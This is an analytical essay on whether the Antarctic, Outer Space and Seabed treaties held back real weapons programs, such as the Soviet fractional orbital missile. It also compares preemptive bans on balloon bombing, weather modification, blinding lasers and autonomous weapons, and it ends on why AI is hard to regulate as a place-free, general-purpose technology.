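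The United States had begun its anti-satellite program before any country put a bomb in orbit, so the ban did not prevent every countermeasure. The agency conceded that the United States would still need "defensive precautions," but hoped to avoid a larger competition.

Schelling's own essay gives a reason to doubt that governments could have met his objection by banning only the orbital weapons that seemed dangerous. He argued that rivals who rely on informal restraint need simple limits that both can recognize, such as no use of nuclear weapons at all, because each can blur a more selective rule in its own favor. The Joint Chiefs' idea of exempting small nuclear weapons had run into the same difficulty.

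## Whether the treaties held back real military programs

According to the disinterest explanation, governments banned only weapons they had already decided not to build, so the treaties changed nothing. The rival explanation is that at least one government would have built more if it had not signed. Both fit the fact that nobody has put a nuclear weapon in Antarctica, in orbit or on the deep seabed. Better evidence of restraint would be a government stopping a funded program because of a ban, later turning down an attractive weapon, or changing a design to comply.

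Evidence on whether the treaties held back real military programs is hard to find, partly because most of the US Air Force's studies of space weapons from the late 1950s are still secret. Much less is public about Soviet decisions. The best-documented case is the fractional orbital missile, which the Soviet Union tested while governments were signing and ratifying the Outer Space Treaty.

### American plans for orbit and the Moon

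American engineers considered satellites as weapons long before anyone could launch one. A 1946 Douglas Aircraft study found that operators could bring a satellite down on a target, but satellites would be more useful for reconnaissance, weather forecasting and communications. Participants at a 1949 Rand conference agreed that atomic warheads were too heavy for the rockets of the day. Wernher von Braun, the German-born rocket engineer, disagreed and campaigned for a manned space station that could bomb any place on Earth.

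The US armed services became more ambitious after Sputnik. In 1959 the Army produced Project Horizon, a plan of more than 400 pages for a lunar base with a nuclear reactor and a crew of up to twelve. *The Province of All Mankind* reports that the Army hoped to start building in 1964 and wanted a priority like that of the Manhattan Project. The Army argued that forces on the Moon would deter an attack because an enemy would find them extremely difficult to destroy. The Air Force commissioned studies of a lunar observatory and of a "strategic interplanetary" system, and both included plans for nuclear weapons. Another Air Force study considered exploding a nuclear bomb on the Moon, partly to impress Soviet leaders.

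None of these projects went beyond planning. In 1958, five years before the General Assembly resolution, the Pentagon's civilian leaders told the Air Force to leave orbital bombing out of its plans. In the same period, the Defense Department's new research agency, ARPA, had the Air Force stop calling its military satellites a "weapons system" because the name might provoke foreign protests. Officials rejected Project Horizon and similar schemes for reasons of cost, technology, bureaucracy and politics.

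The American record therefore mostly supports the disinterest explanation. Buono argues that political and ethical objections hurt these plans as much as technical and financial ones. If so, the wish to keep space peaceful did affect the plans, but through American policy before there was a treaty. The United States later gave up a satellite interceptor, a military space plane and the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, but these cancellations are no better evidence that the treaty held programs back, because it did not forbid any of them as such.

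### How the Soviet missile worked

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles, so radar can detect it from far away. In the 1960s American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England faced north, the direction from which Soviet missiles would come, and could give about fifteen minutes' warning. The fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) was a way to evade them. The missile put its warhead into an orbit only about 100 miles high, and a small rocket then slowed the warhead so that it fell before completing a circuit.

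An orbiting warhead has no range limit, so it could fly over Antarctica and reach the United States from the south. Its target could not be predicted from its path until it began to descend. According to FAS's *R-36O / SL-X-?*, a technical profile of the missile, American planners thought the Soviets would use it just before a larger attack, to destroy bomber airfields, missile-defense radars and command posts. It was too inaccurate to destroy hardened targets such as missile silos. Russian sources put its typical miss at 1,100 meters, and Western estimates ranged from 1,800 to 5,500 meters.

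Three Soviet design bureaus competed to build the missile. Sergei Korolev's version, the GR-1, never flew, but the Soviets paraded it in Red Square as a working weapon. Gyűrösi (2010), in *The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System Program*, considers this a deliberate deception, which convinced Western analysts that the GR-1 was in service. The Soviet government instead chose Mikhail Yangel's design, a 180-ton modified R-36 intercontinental missile.

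In January 1966, American officials doubted the rockets that the Soviet Union had paraded, and they were right about the GR-1. But their paper, *Soviet Orbital Rockets and the US MOL*, described the parades and Soviet statements as the only evidence that Moscow was considering such weapons. Yangel's missile had made its first test flight six weeks earlier, on 16 December 1965, according to FAS. That same day, Llewellyn Thompson held the last of his three meetings with Anatoly Dobrynin about whether the Soviet Union would respect the resolution on bombs in orbit.

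After two failures in 1966, the Soviets launched the missile nine times between 25 January and 28 October 1967. *The Province of All Mankind* describes a test two days before the treaty was signed as the first complete success. The program continued without interruption after the signing and after the treaty entered into force, eighteen days before the last launch of the year.

### Why Washington did not call it a violation

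Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced the Soviet tests at a press conference on 3 November 1967. He said they did not violate the treaty because the missiles had carried no nuclear warheads, had come down before completing an orbit, and were still in development, a stage the treaty did not forbid. He added that the system's disadvantages for an attacker far outweighed its advantages, and that a new American radar would soon be able to detect the missiles.

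McNamara's argument about incomplete orbits drew immediate objections. Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the president's space council, wrote the next day that a spacecraft is in orbit once it has the height and speed to go all the way around, even if it is brought down early. State Department officials, whom McNamara had not warned, also found nothing in the treaty that limited it to full circuits. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* reproduces the reply of Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff. Keeny accepted Welsh's technical point but thought the treaty's drafters had not meant to cover this case. He also noticed that the Soviet missile could clearly make several circuits. By stressing the incomplete orbit, McNamara had implied that a longer test would be illegal even without a warhead, so Keeny advised officials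 to put less emphasis on that argument.

The lack of a warhead was a much better argument. Article IV bans objects "carrying" nuclear weapons, and nobody had evidence that the missiles carried any, so the tests were lawful however far they flew.

Using the weapon in a real attack, however, would put a nuclear warhead into orbit. An administration statement quoted by The Space Review said the treaty was meant to stop governments from keeping bombs overhead "as a terror or blackmail threat during peacetime." On this reading, a missile that would carry its warhead into orbit only in wartime was no different from an ordinary intercontinental missile. This is a plausible account of what the negotiators wanted, but Article IV contains no exception for wartime.

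The administration also had political reasons to be lenient. An earlier article in The Space Review argues that the administration needed Soviet help to finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that this mattered more than a close reading of the Outer Space Treaty. Keeny warned that if the United States made accusations it could not prove, it would seem to be using the treaty for short-term advantage. The later article suggests that leniency also gave legal cover to American nuclear-armed rockets designed to destroy missiles and satellites in space. But those rockets would have exploded without entering orbit, so they were lawful even by Welsh's definition.

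The 1967 interpretation has lasted. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a new missile, the Sarmat, and showed a film of it reaching the United States from the south. The State Department complained that Russia's new weapons violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but it did not mention Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. In 2021 China tested a fractional orbital weapon with a maneuvering glide vehicle. The Space Review concludes that the United States has no good legal objection if China or Russia deploys such a weapon, because of the position Washington took in 1967.

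### Deployment and withdrawal

The Soviet Union began deploying the missile in November 1968 and put the first regiment on alert on 25 August 1969. It built only 18 silos, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*, and NTI's *Baikonur Cosmodrome* places all 18 missiles at the center where Sputnik was launched. Testing stopped in 1971.

Buono reports that the Soviets kept the warheads in separate storage until 1972. The treaty did not require this, since Article IV does not restrict an armed missile in its silo. The practice may have been an effort to comply with the treaty, but safety or central control of warheads could explain it just as well.

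It is also unclear whether the Soviets limited the missile to part of an orbit because of the treaty. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that Moscow introduced the word "fractional" to keep within the letter of the rules, while The Space Review says that the term came from the West. Soviet engineers had started work in 1961, before any rule against orbital weapons existed, and in 1965 a Soviet marshal had boasted of striking on the first or any later orbit. The short test flights fit the treaty, but they also brought the test vehicles down on Soviet territory, where, as FAS notes, engineers could watch the descent and impact.

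The missile lost most of its value during the 1970s, as the United States built new radars in California and Massachusetts that covered the southern approaches. Gyűrösi points out that this left the Soviets with an expensive missile that carried one warhead and took longer to arrive than newer missiles carrying several. Buono cites another explanation, from a 1991 report by Russia's strategic missile forces, that does not involve international law. The report attributed the program's slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defense for the weapon to get around.

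The two governments banned the weapon by name in SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, signed in June 1979. Each side promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles." The Soviets were to dismantle or destroy 12 of the 18 launchers and could convert the other six to test other missiles. The United States never ratified SALT II, but FAS and Gyűrösi both say the Soviets withdrew the missiles in 1983 to comply with it.

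SALT II banned much that the Outer Space Treaty had left out. It covered research and testing as well as deployment, and it explicitly named fractional orbital missiles, which American officials had said in 1967 did not violate the earlier treaty. But SALT II is only modest evidence that law restrained the Soviet Union, because the Soviet missile was obsolete in its original role by 1983.

### Missile defense in orbit

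An American case comes closer to showing that the treaty blocked something officers wanted. In June 1967 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon planned to put nuclear-armed satellites in orbit to destroy incoming missiles. The Joint Chiefs had tried to keep this option open in 1963. The State Department concluded internally that the system would violate the treaty, because it would keep nuclear weapons in orbit permanently and nobody could tell defensive ones from offensive ones. This opinion, described in The Space Review, shows that the treaty ruled out an option, but not that the Pentagon had a funded program or that lawyers stopped one.

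Project Excalibur, a proposed laser powered by a nuclear explosion, may have been a design that complied with the treaty. It was studied in the 1980s under President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which explored ways to shoot down missiles from space. Missiles would have carried the laser into space only once an attack had begun, which fits the American interpretation of 1967. A version waiting in orbit would have broken the treaty. The Space Review makes this comparison but offers no evidence that Excalibur's designers chose the arrangement for legal reasons.

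Article IV's ban does not cover interceptors without nuclear warheads, so a government may put thousands of them in orbit to attack missiles. Buono finds that the treaty did little to slow work on conventional space weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, including anti-satellite weapons, interceptors that destroy a target by hitting it, and particle beams.

A very destructive conventional weapon might be an exception. The Space Review discusses the old idea of dropping tungsten rods from satellites onto targets on Earth, and suggests that the rods might count as weapons of mass destruction if they hit with the force of a small nuclear weapon. The 1948 United Nations definition gives this argument some support because it includes future weapons with comparable effects. The argument would not apply to an interceptor that destroys a single missile.

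### What historians have concluded

Writing during the debate over Reagan's program, the historian Walter McDougall called the Outer Space Treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. He mocked diplomats for celebrating as if it had stopped armed astronauts from fighting colonial wars on the Moon. But he credited the treaty with helping space technology develop in an orderly way and with opening space to developing countries.

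Everett Dolman, a political scientist, is more dismissive, seeing the treaty as "a slick diplomatic maneuver" that bought the United States time and checked Soviet expansion. This is a harsh view of American motives, but if the treaty did check Soviet expansion, it had a strategic effect and was more than a gesture.

Hal Brands, also a historian, views the Outer Space Treaty more favorably. He describes it as part of President Johnson's effort against the arms race and argues that it helped create the atmosphere for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later limits on missiles. This could be true even if the treaty never stopped a weapon. The claim is hard to test, though, because the test ban and the fear left by the Cuban missile crisis were also pushing the two governments in that direction.

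Buono's position in *The Province of All Mankind* falls between these views. He says that the treaty had some effect but could not be relied on to stop weapons programs. Opponents of the fractional missile, anti-satellite weapons and Reagan's program all used it to make their case. He thinks it reasonable to speculate that without agreed principles, rivalry might have pushed governments towards the Air Force's vision of space. General Earle Wheeler similarly told the Senate in 1967 that world opinion would discourage a state from breaking the treaty.

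Buono is persuasive about the public debate, but his claim about what would have happened otherwise is weaker, and he presents it only as speculation. The Air Force's plans had already failed under Eisenhower and Kennedy, so their cost and the improvement of missiles and submarines must be part of why they did not return. McDougall is right about conventional weapons, but the treaty does not ban those from orbit.

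### The suspected Russian anti-satellite weapon

The nuclear anti-satellite weapon that the United States accuses Russia of developing is a harder test for the Outer Space Treaty than any orbital bomber was. The treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was easy to accept in 1967 because missiles could do an orbital bomber's job better. But a single nuclear explosion in orbit can disable many satellites at once, and armed forces and economies now depend on satellites far more than they did in the 1960s. Such a weapon could be worth having for a state that relies on satellites less than its rival does.

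Keeping such a weapon in orbit would break Article IV even under the lenient American interpretation of 1967, because officials then said the treaty was meant to prevent nuclear weapons from being stationed in orbit in peacetime. Developing the weapon on the ground or launching test satellites without a warhead would not break the treaty. American officials suspect that Russia's Kosmos 2553 was such a test satellite. The United States itself once kept nuclear-armed Thor rockets ready on the ground to destroy satellites, under Program 437.

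The Security Council resolution that Russia vetoed in April 2024 would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. It also urged states not to develop such weapons for use in orbit, which the 1967 treaty does not forbid. The veto did not change Russia's duties under the treaty. In 1965, by contrast, Moscow answered American doubts by publicly repeating that it would keep bombs out of orbit. The 2024 vote does not prove that Russia intends to deploy such a weapon, because Russia may have objected to the clause on development or to an American attempt to isolate it.

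Buono wrote in 2025 that no country had broken the ban on nuclear weapons in space. If Russia has a working weapon and keeps it on the ground, that would be the best evidence so far that the treaty restrains a government with something to gain by breaking it. Outsiders would still struggle to tell legal restraint from fear of retaliation, or from concern for Russia's own satellites and China's.

The Outer Space Treaty probably did not stop any program that existed when governments signed it. Confidence in this is fairly high for the United States, whose officials had rejected orbital bombing years earlier, and moderate for the Soviet Union, which carried on with its missile. By banning nuclear-armed defensive satellites and giving critics a clear rule to cite, the treaty may have made it less likely that either country would later keep nuclear weapons in orbit, but confidence in this effect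 is low.

### Missiles on the seabed

There is less evidence of a weapon that the Seabed Treaty could have stopped. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had defended seabed missiles only as something the United States might one day need, and submarines were already a better way to hide missiles under water. A submarine can also return to port for repairs, whereas crews would have had to repair a seabed silo in place.

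The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) was signed eight years after the Seabed Treaty. It prohibited both countries from developing, testing or deploying missile launchers that are fixed to the seabed or crawl along it. The ban also covered the beds of internal and inland waters, so it would have closed the gap for seas that Moscow claimed as its own, which had worried the Joint Chiefs in 1969. The clause does not mention warheads, so it appears to ban launchers for conventional missiles too.

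Negotiators may have added these rules because they thought someone might still build such launchers, or because neither side minded giving up a weapon it did not have. The second reason fits better with the seabed talks of 1969, in which the United States refused to give up the listening devices it was using. The Seabed Treaty probably held back no real program, but confidence in this is moderate because navies keep weapons research secret and a serious project could still come to light.

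### Military plans for Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty almost certainly did not end a weapons program. American officials worried about missiles in Antarctica but cited no plan by any government to put them there, and the Atomic Energy Commission had no particular plans for explosions on the ice.

The Antarctic Treaty did change what governments did in other ways. The United States gave up the right to set off civilian nuclear explosions in Antarctica and later had to ship its McMurdo reactor home. Neither mattered much militarily, but both are clear cases of a government accepting a burden because of a rule.

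The treaty may also have prevented a military rivalry over territory. Soldiers and bases would have been an obvious way to back a claim, and the freeze on claims removed the legal reward for sending them. Confidence that this kept the continent more peaceful is only moderate, because the cold, distance and expense would have discouraged large garrisons anyway. Those obstacles had not, however, stopped governments from competing over the land before the treaty.

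## Early bans on a kind of weapon: balloons, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Governments have also tried to ban some kinds of weapon everywhere before armed forces fielded them. In 1899 they banned bombing from balloons for five years, then let the ban lapse as aircraft improved. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, and that ban has largely held. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write an agreement, which might not be binding.

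Scholars sometimes call preemptive bans ex ante regulation. In 1928 the lawyer Morton Royse suggested that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely states are to restrict it. The history of balloon bombing broadly supports him, but it also shows that when a weapon looks promising, states that fear it can begin to support a ban.

### Balloons and the five-year ban of 1899

Armies had used balloons for observation since the 1790s, and in 1849 Austria tried to bomb Venice with unmanned ones. In 1899, when crews still had little control over where a balloon went, delegates from 26 governments met at The Hague to discuss the laws of war. They agreed to ban for five years the launching of "projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature."

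Some delegates wanted a permanent ban, but Captain William Crozier of the United States argued that a steerable airship might one day drop explosives accurately enough to shorten battles and save lives. He thought governments should not permanently give up such a weapon before they had seen it.

Austria-Hungary, China, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Spain were among the states that ratified the ban, but Britain refused. Lord Wolseley, one of its most senior soldiers, had urged the army to explore dropping bombs from balloons, arguing that better weapons could make up for smaller numbers.

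When the governments met again in 1907, several had changed their positions. France, Germany and Italy now opposed extending the ban, which the lawyer Arthur Kuhn attributed in 1910 to the progress each had made in aeronautics. Britain, which had come to fear that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, supported extending it. The conference adopted an extension, but too few of the major powers ratified it to make it effective. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, and by the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

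The balloon ban failed because it expired just as governments were learning what aircraft could do, and those that expected to lead in aircraft would not renew it. Its wording did not cause the failure, since the phrase "other new methods" covered airplanes even though nobody had flown one when the ban was written.

### Whether a failed ban can help later

The conference of 1907 tried to renew the ban and also amended the rules of land warfare to forbid the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means," which covered attacks from the air. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules against bombing meant to terrorize civilians. No government adopted them, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned air raids in Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1977 governments finally agreed on detailed treaty rules for attacks on land targets, including attacks from the air.

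Some scholars conclude from this history that even an early ban that fails can be worthwhile, because it gives later negotiators a template. They find a better example in the ban on explosive bullets. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, 19 states renounced these bullets in wars among themselves, so Britain could still use them in its colonies. In the 1890s Britain began making "dum-dum" bullets, which expanded inside the body but did not explode. The declaration did not cover them, but critics in Parliament said that they violated its spirit. The Hague conference of 1899 banned them, partly because delegates thought they were so similar to the bullets states had already renounced. Britain accepted this ban in 1907.

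The bullet ban is fairly strong evidence for the template argument, since the delegates used the earlier text to defeat British objections, though some of them also wanted to deprive Britain of a useful weapon. The evidence from bombing is weaker. Air forces destroyed whole cities in the 78 years between the balloon ban and the rules of 1977, and governments might have written the same rules in response to that destruction even without the balloon ban.

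### The 1977 convention on environmental modification

Between 1967 and 1972 the United States secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia, hoping heavier rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. In 1975, after the program became public, American and Soviet negotiators presented identical drafts of a ban in Geneva. The Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977.

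The convention prohibits the hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes if their effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe." Any one of the three is enough. The negotiators defined these terms in an understanding recorded alongside the text. Widespread means on the scale of several hundred square kilometers, and long-lasting means lasting for months, or about a season. Severe means causing serious or significant harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

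A state may therefore alter the weather in war if the effects stay below all three thresholds. It may also do research, because the convention bans only hostile use. The negotiators listed earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in ocean currents among the effects they had in mind. No government knew how to cause these deliberately, so the ban on them was preemptive and governments gave up nothing by accepting it, which fits the disinterest explanation. For rainmaking, however, the ban followed a five-year military program.

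### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and engineers knew that a similar beam could destroy a person's eyesight. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. They made little progress at first because most governments regarded the weapon as science fiction.

The US Army, however, was developing a rifle-mounted laser to find and disable enemy optical equipment. The laser could also damage the eyes of anyone looking through that equipment. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people. The advertisements helped the campaign for a ban, because officials could no longer dismiss the weapon as a distant possibility.

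The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had no victims of blinding lasers to show the public, so it compared the lasers with the poison gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Human Rights Watch lobbied in the United States, and in 1995 Secretary of Defense William Perry announced that his department would prohibit using lasers to blind people deliberately. The department also canceled its research program shortly before the negotiators met.

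The ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which governments can add separate agreements on particular weapons. Governments adopted the protocol in October 1995. Its first article prohibits the use of any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if the weapon also has other uses in combat. The rule protects "unenhanced vision," meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. States also may not transfer such weapons to anyone. Permanent blindness means an irreversible loss that leaves vision, measured with both eyes, worse than 20/200 on a standard eye chart.

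The protocol leaves most military lasers lawful. Armies may use them to measure distances, guide bombs, burn through drones, dazzle people temporarily, and attack cameras and gunsights. The ban expressly does not cover blindness that results incidentally from such legitimate use, but states must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid it, including training. The protocol also does not prohibit developing, making or storing blinding lasers.

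These exemptions help explain why governments accepted the ban. They saw little military use for blinding lasers and could keep the lasers they valued, much as the superpowers kept submarines and listening devices under the Seabed Treaty. Blinding also seemed especially cruel because doctors could not treat it.

Even so, the laser ban comes closer to restraining a real program than the treaties on places do. During the campaign and negotiations for a ban, the Defense Department gave up laser work it had been funding. The protocol did not yet exist, so the decision shows the effect of the campaign more than the effect of the law.

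### The campaign against autonomous weapons

In April 2013 a group of nongovernmental organizations started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, hoping to repeat this success. Governments held their first meeting of experts on the subject under the same convention in May 2014. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. At a review conference in 2021 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

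In 2023 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked its group of experts on autonomous weapons to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature," according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair turned these elements into a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view.

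Supporters also went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and by 166 to 3 in 2024. The United States voted for both but against a further resolution in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a call for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). These votes showed how many governments wanted a treaty, but they could not oblige anyone to negotiate one.

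### What governments want

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama are pressing hardest for a treaty. The ICRC has supplied much of their argument. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is wounded or trying to surrender, and the ICRC doubts that a machine can recognize either in the confusion of battle. Human rights groups also fear that cheap autonomous drones will reach terrorists and repressive police forces. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) gives the example of a swarm programmed to kill everyone carrying a poster.

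The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricting the rest.

The United States prefers national controls and non-binding guidelines. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Trump administration repeated in March 2026 that it does not prohibit their "development or employment," according to *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times. American officials regard the technology as essential in future wars. They have also argued in Geneva that greater precision could spare civilians, an argument close to the one Crozier made about airships in 1899.

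Russia has long held that existing humanitarian law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. It obstructed the talks more than the United States did, but the two sought similar changes to the text. At a session in Geneva before the Review Conference, their delegations spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Both countries are developing these weapons and don't want to limit their options.

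China told the expert group in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition was extremely narrow, covering only a weapon that operates without any human intervention, that nobody can stop once it has started, that kills indiscriminately and that can learn to exceed its makers' expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not switch off, so a ban using this definition would barely restrict China. China's openness to a new protocol in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on the weapons it is building.

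India chaired the first formal expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 but voted against the General Assembly's resolution in 2023. Its government considers a binding treaty premature and wants to keep the subject in Geneva, where decisions require its consent. The Hindustan Times article argues that India should lead the effort instead, and mentions the export controls that other governments created after India's 1974 nuclear test.

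### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for a conference they hold every five years. In October, 50 states led by Ireland had proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The United States suggested taking five years to draft guidelines.

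On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state supported this. Delegates continued informally, and on Thursday Russia asked for changes to parts of the draft report that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was not acting in good faith, whereas the American delegation had sought a compromise.

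News reports conflict on France and Germany. The Guardian and NPR listed both among the 50 states before the conference, but RBC-Ukraine grouped them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which preferred a non-binding agreement. France was also promoting a mix of binding and non-binding rules, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

The conference asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva*, 2026). The experts are also to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, which asked only for elements of an instrument, but any party can still block a binding result.

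Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be viewed positively or negatively. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed to go on talking "for the 14th year," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

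Supporters could now negotiate outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch noted that governments can conclude a treaty in 15 months. But the United States and Russia stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of a new one. The United States still stopped deploying landmines for a time and reduced its stockpile, so such a treaty may have some influence on states that do not join.

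### What armed forces have already fielded

Whether a ban on autonomous weapons would still be preemptive depends on which functions it covers. Some weapons have selected and attacked targets on their own for decades. Since 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire at incoming missiles automatically once the crew switches it on. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. A treaty banning all weapons that can select and attack targets on their own would require many countries to give up equipment they rely on.

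Armed forces also use AI to find targets for people to approve. Israel and the United States have used such systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The American military hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. People approving targets at that speed may have little time to check them. A proposed rule requiring a proper check met resistance partly because it would regulate something armed forces already do.

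In Ukraine, some attack drones can lock onto a target that the operator has chosen and complete the flight if jamming cuts the radio link. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but say that people will still decide whether to strike. Operators still control ground robots.

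It is much less clear whether anyone has used weapons that select and kill people without human approval. NPR's report for WGCU says that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. Experts cited by the German news agency DPA, in the IBTimes UK article, see no evidence yet that armed forces are using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely, and press reports since 2023 have made similar claims about Ukraine. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person approved its last attack.

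On this evidence, a ban on weapons that find and attack people without human approval would still be largely preemptive in late 2026, because no armed force is known to depend on them. Confidence in this conclusion is moderate, since governments keep such capabilities secret and the technology is close to use. Some experts told NPR that such weapons were only months away.

### Definition, usefulness and timing

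| | Balloon bombing | Environmental modification | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Broad: balloons and similar new methods | Hostile use above thresholds of area, duration or harm | Narrow: lasers designed to blind permanently | None agreed |
| Expected usefulness | Low in 1899, high for some powers by 1907 | Doubtful for rain, unknown for larger effects | Low | High |
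| State of the weapon | Tried once or twice, with poor results | Rainmaking already used, the rest speculative | In development and on sale | Some functions in service for decades, others unproven |
| Result | Lapsed after five years | In force since 1978 | In force since 1998 | Talks due to continue until 2028 |

How useful governments expected a weapon to be explains more of these results than how the weapon was defined. The 1899 balloon ban had a wide definition, but governments abandoned the ban once some of them wanted the weapon. The consensus rule also cannot fully explain the failure in November 2026. Any government could have blocked the laser protocol under the same convention in 1995, but none wanted blinding lasers enough to do so.

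A definition can still make a ban easier to accept by separating the weapon that people object to from similar ones that armies value. The laser protocol did this by defining the banned weapon by its designers' intent. The ICRC has tried to do the same by focusing its proposal on unpredictable weapons and attacks on people. Autonomous weapons are harder to separate from similar ones because a software change can turn a drone that waits for approval into one that does not.

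Acting earlier would not necessarily have helped. Sweden and Switzerland found little interest in a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, when the weapons seemed imaginary. They succeeded nine years later, when manufacturers were offering the lasers for sale but no army relied on them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons started at a similar stage in 2013, at least for weapons that would hunt people. But the major powers already expected autonomy to be valuable, and the war in Ukraine has since given them more reason to think so.

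## Places and general-purpose technology as objects of a ban

The treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed each ban weapons from an area, but a ban on a use of AI has no area to refer to. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that its many civilian and military uses share the same components. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They note that arms treaties of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries restricted submarines, aircraft and poison gas but did not try to restrict the underlying science and technology.

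### What a ban gains from covering a place

A ban on weapons in a place has a boundary that can be drawn on a map, such as a line of latitude or a distance from the coast. Governments have argued about the edges, as they did over weapons that complete only part of an orbit, but nobody disputes most of the area. AI is much harder to define. Lamberth and Scharre write that banning all military AI would be like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization." A workable ban has to define a particular use of AI in words.

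A geographic ban can also make the presence of an object unlawful, whatever its purpose. An inspector who finds a nuclear weapon on the deep seabed does not need to know what its owner planned to do with it. Some treaty rules do depend on purpose. For example, soldiers may work in Antarctica if their work is peaceful. With AI, purpose nearly always matters. An army could use the same language model to write supply orders or to pick targets, so finding the model on a military computer would not show how the army used it.

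Civilian activity was also easy to identify when governments wrote these treaties. Few civilians worked in Antarctica or in space, so negotiators could exempt research stations and peaceful exploration without creating much of a loophole. By contrast, private companies and research organizations develop most AI, and armed forces adapt it. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that algorithms are already everywhere, unlike rockets in the 1960s.

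Finally, few states could enter these places, whereas many countries and companies can now build or obtain useful AI. The largest models are a partial exception, because only a few companies can afford to train them.

Space is also losing this advantage. Secure World Foundation now counts 13 countries seeking ways to attack satellites (Breaking Defense, *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises*, 2026). The count includes jamming, which is much easier than putting a weapon in orbit. Almudena Azcárate Ortega, a space law specialist at the foundation, says that two states did most of the negotiating in the 1960s, whereas 193 would now have to agree (Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega, *AI in Outer Space*, 2026).

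### A warhead in orbit and a vision model in a drone

A government that puts a nuclear warhead on a satellite breaks Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty as soon as the satellite is in orbit, even if it never intends to use the weapon. To add a nuclear warhead to an unarmed satellite already in orbit, a government has to launch the warhead rather than just send new software, and other countries can track the launch.

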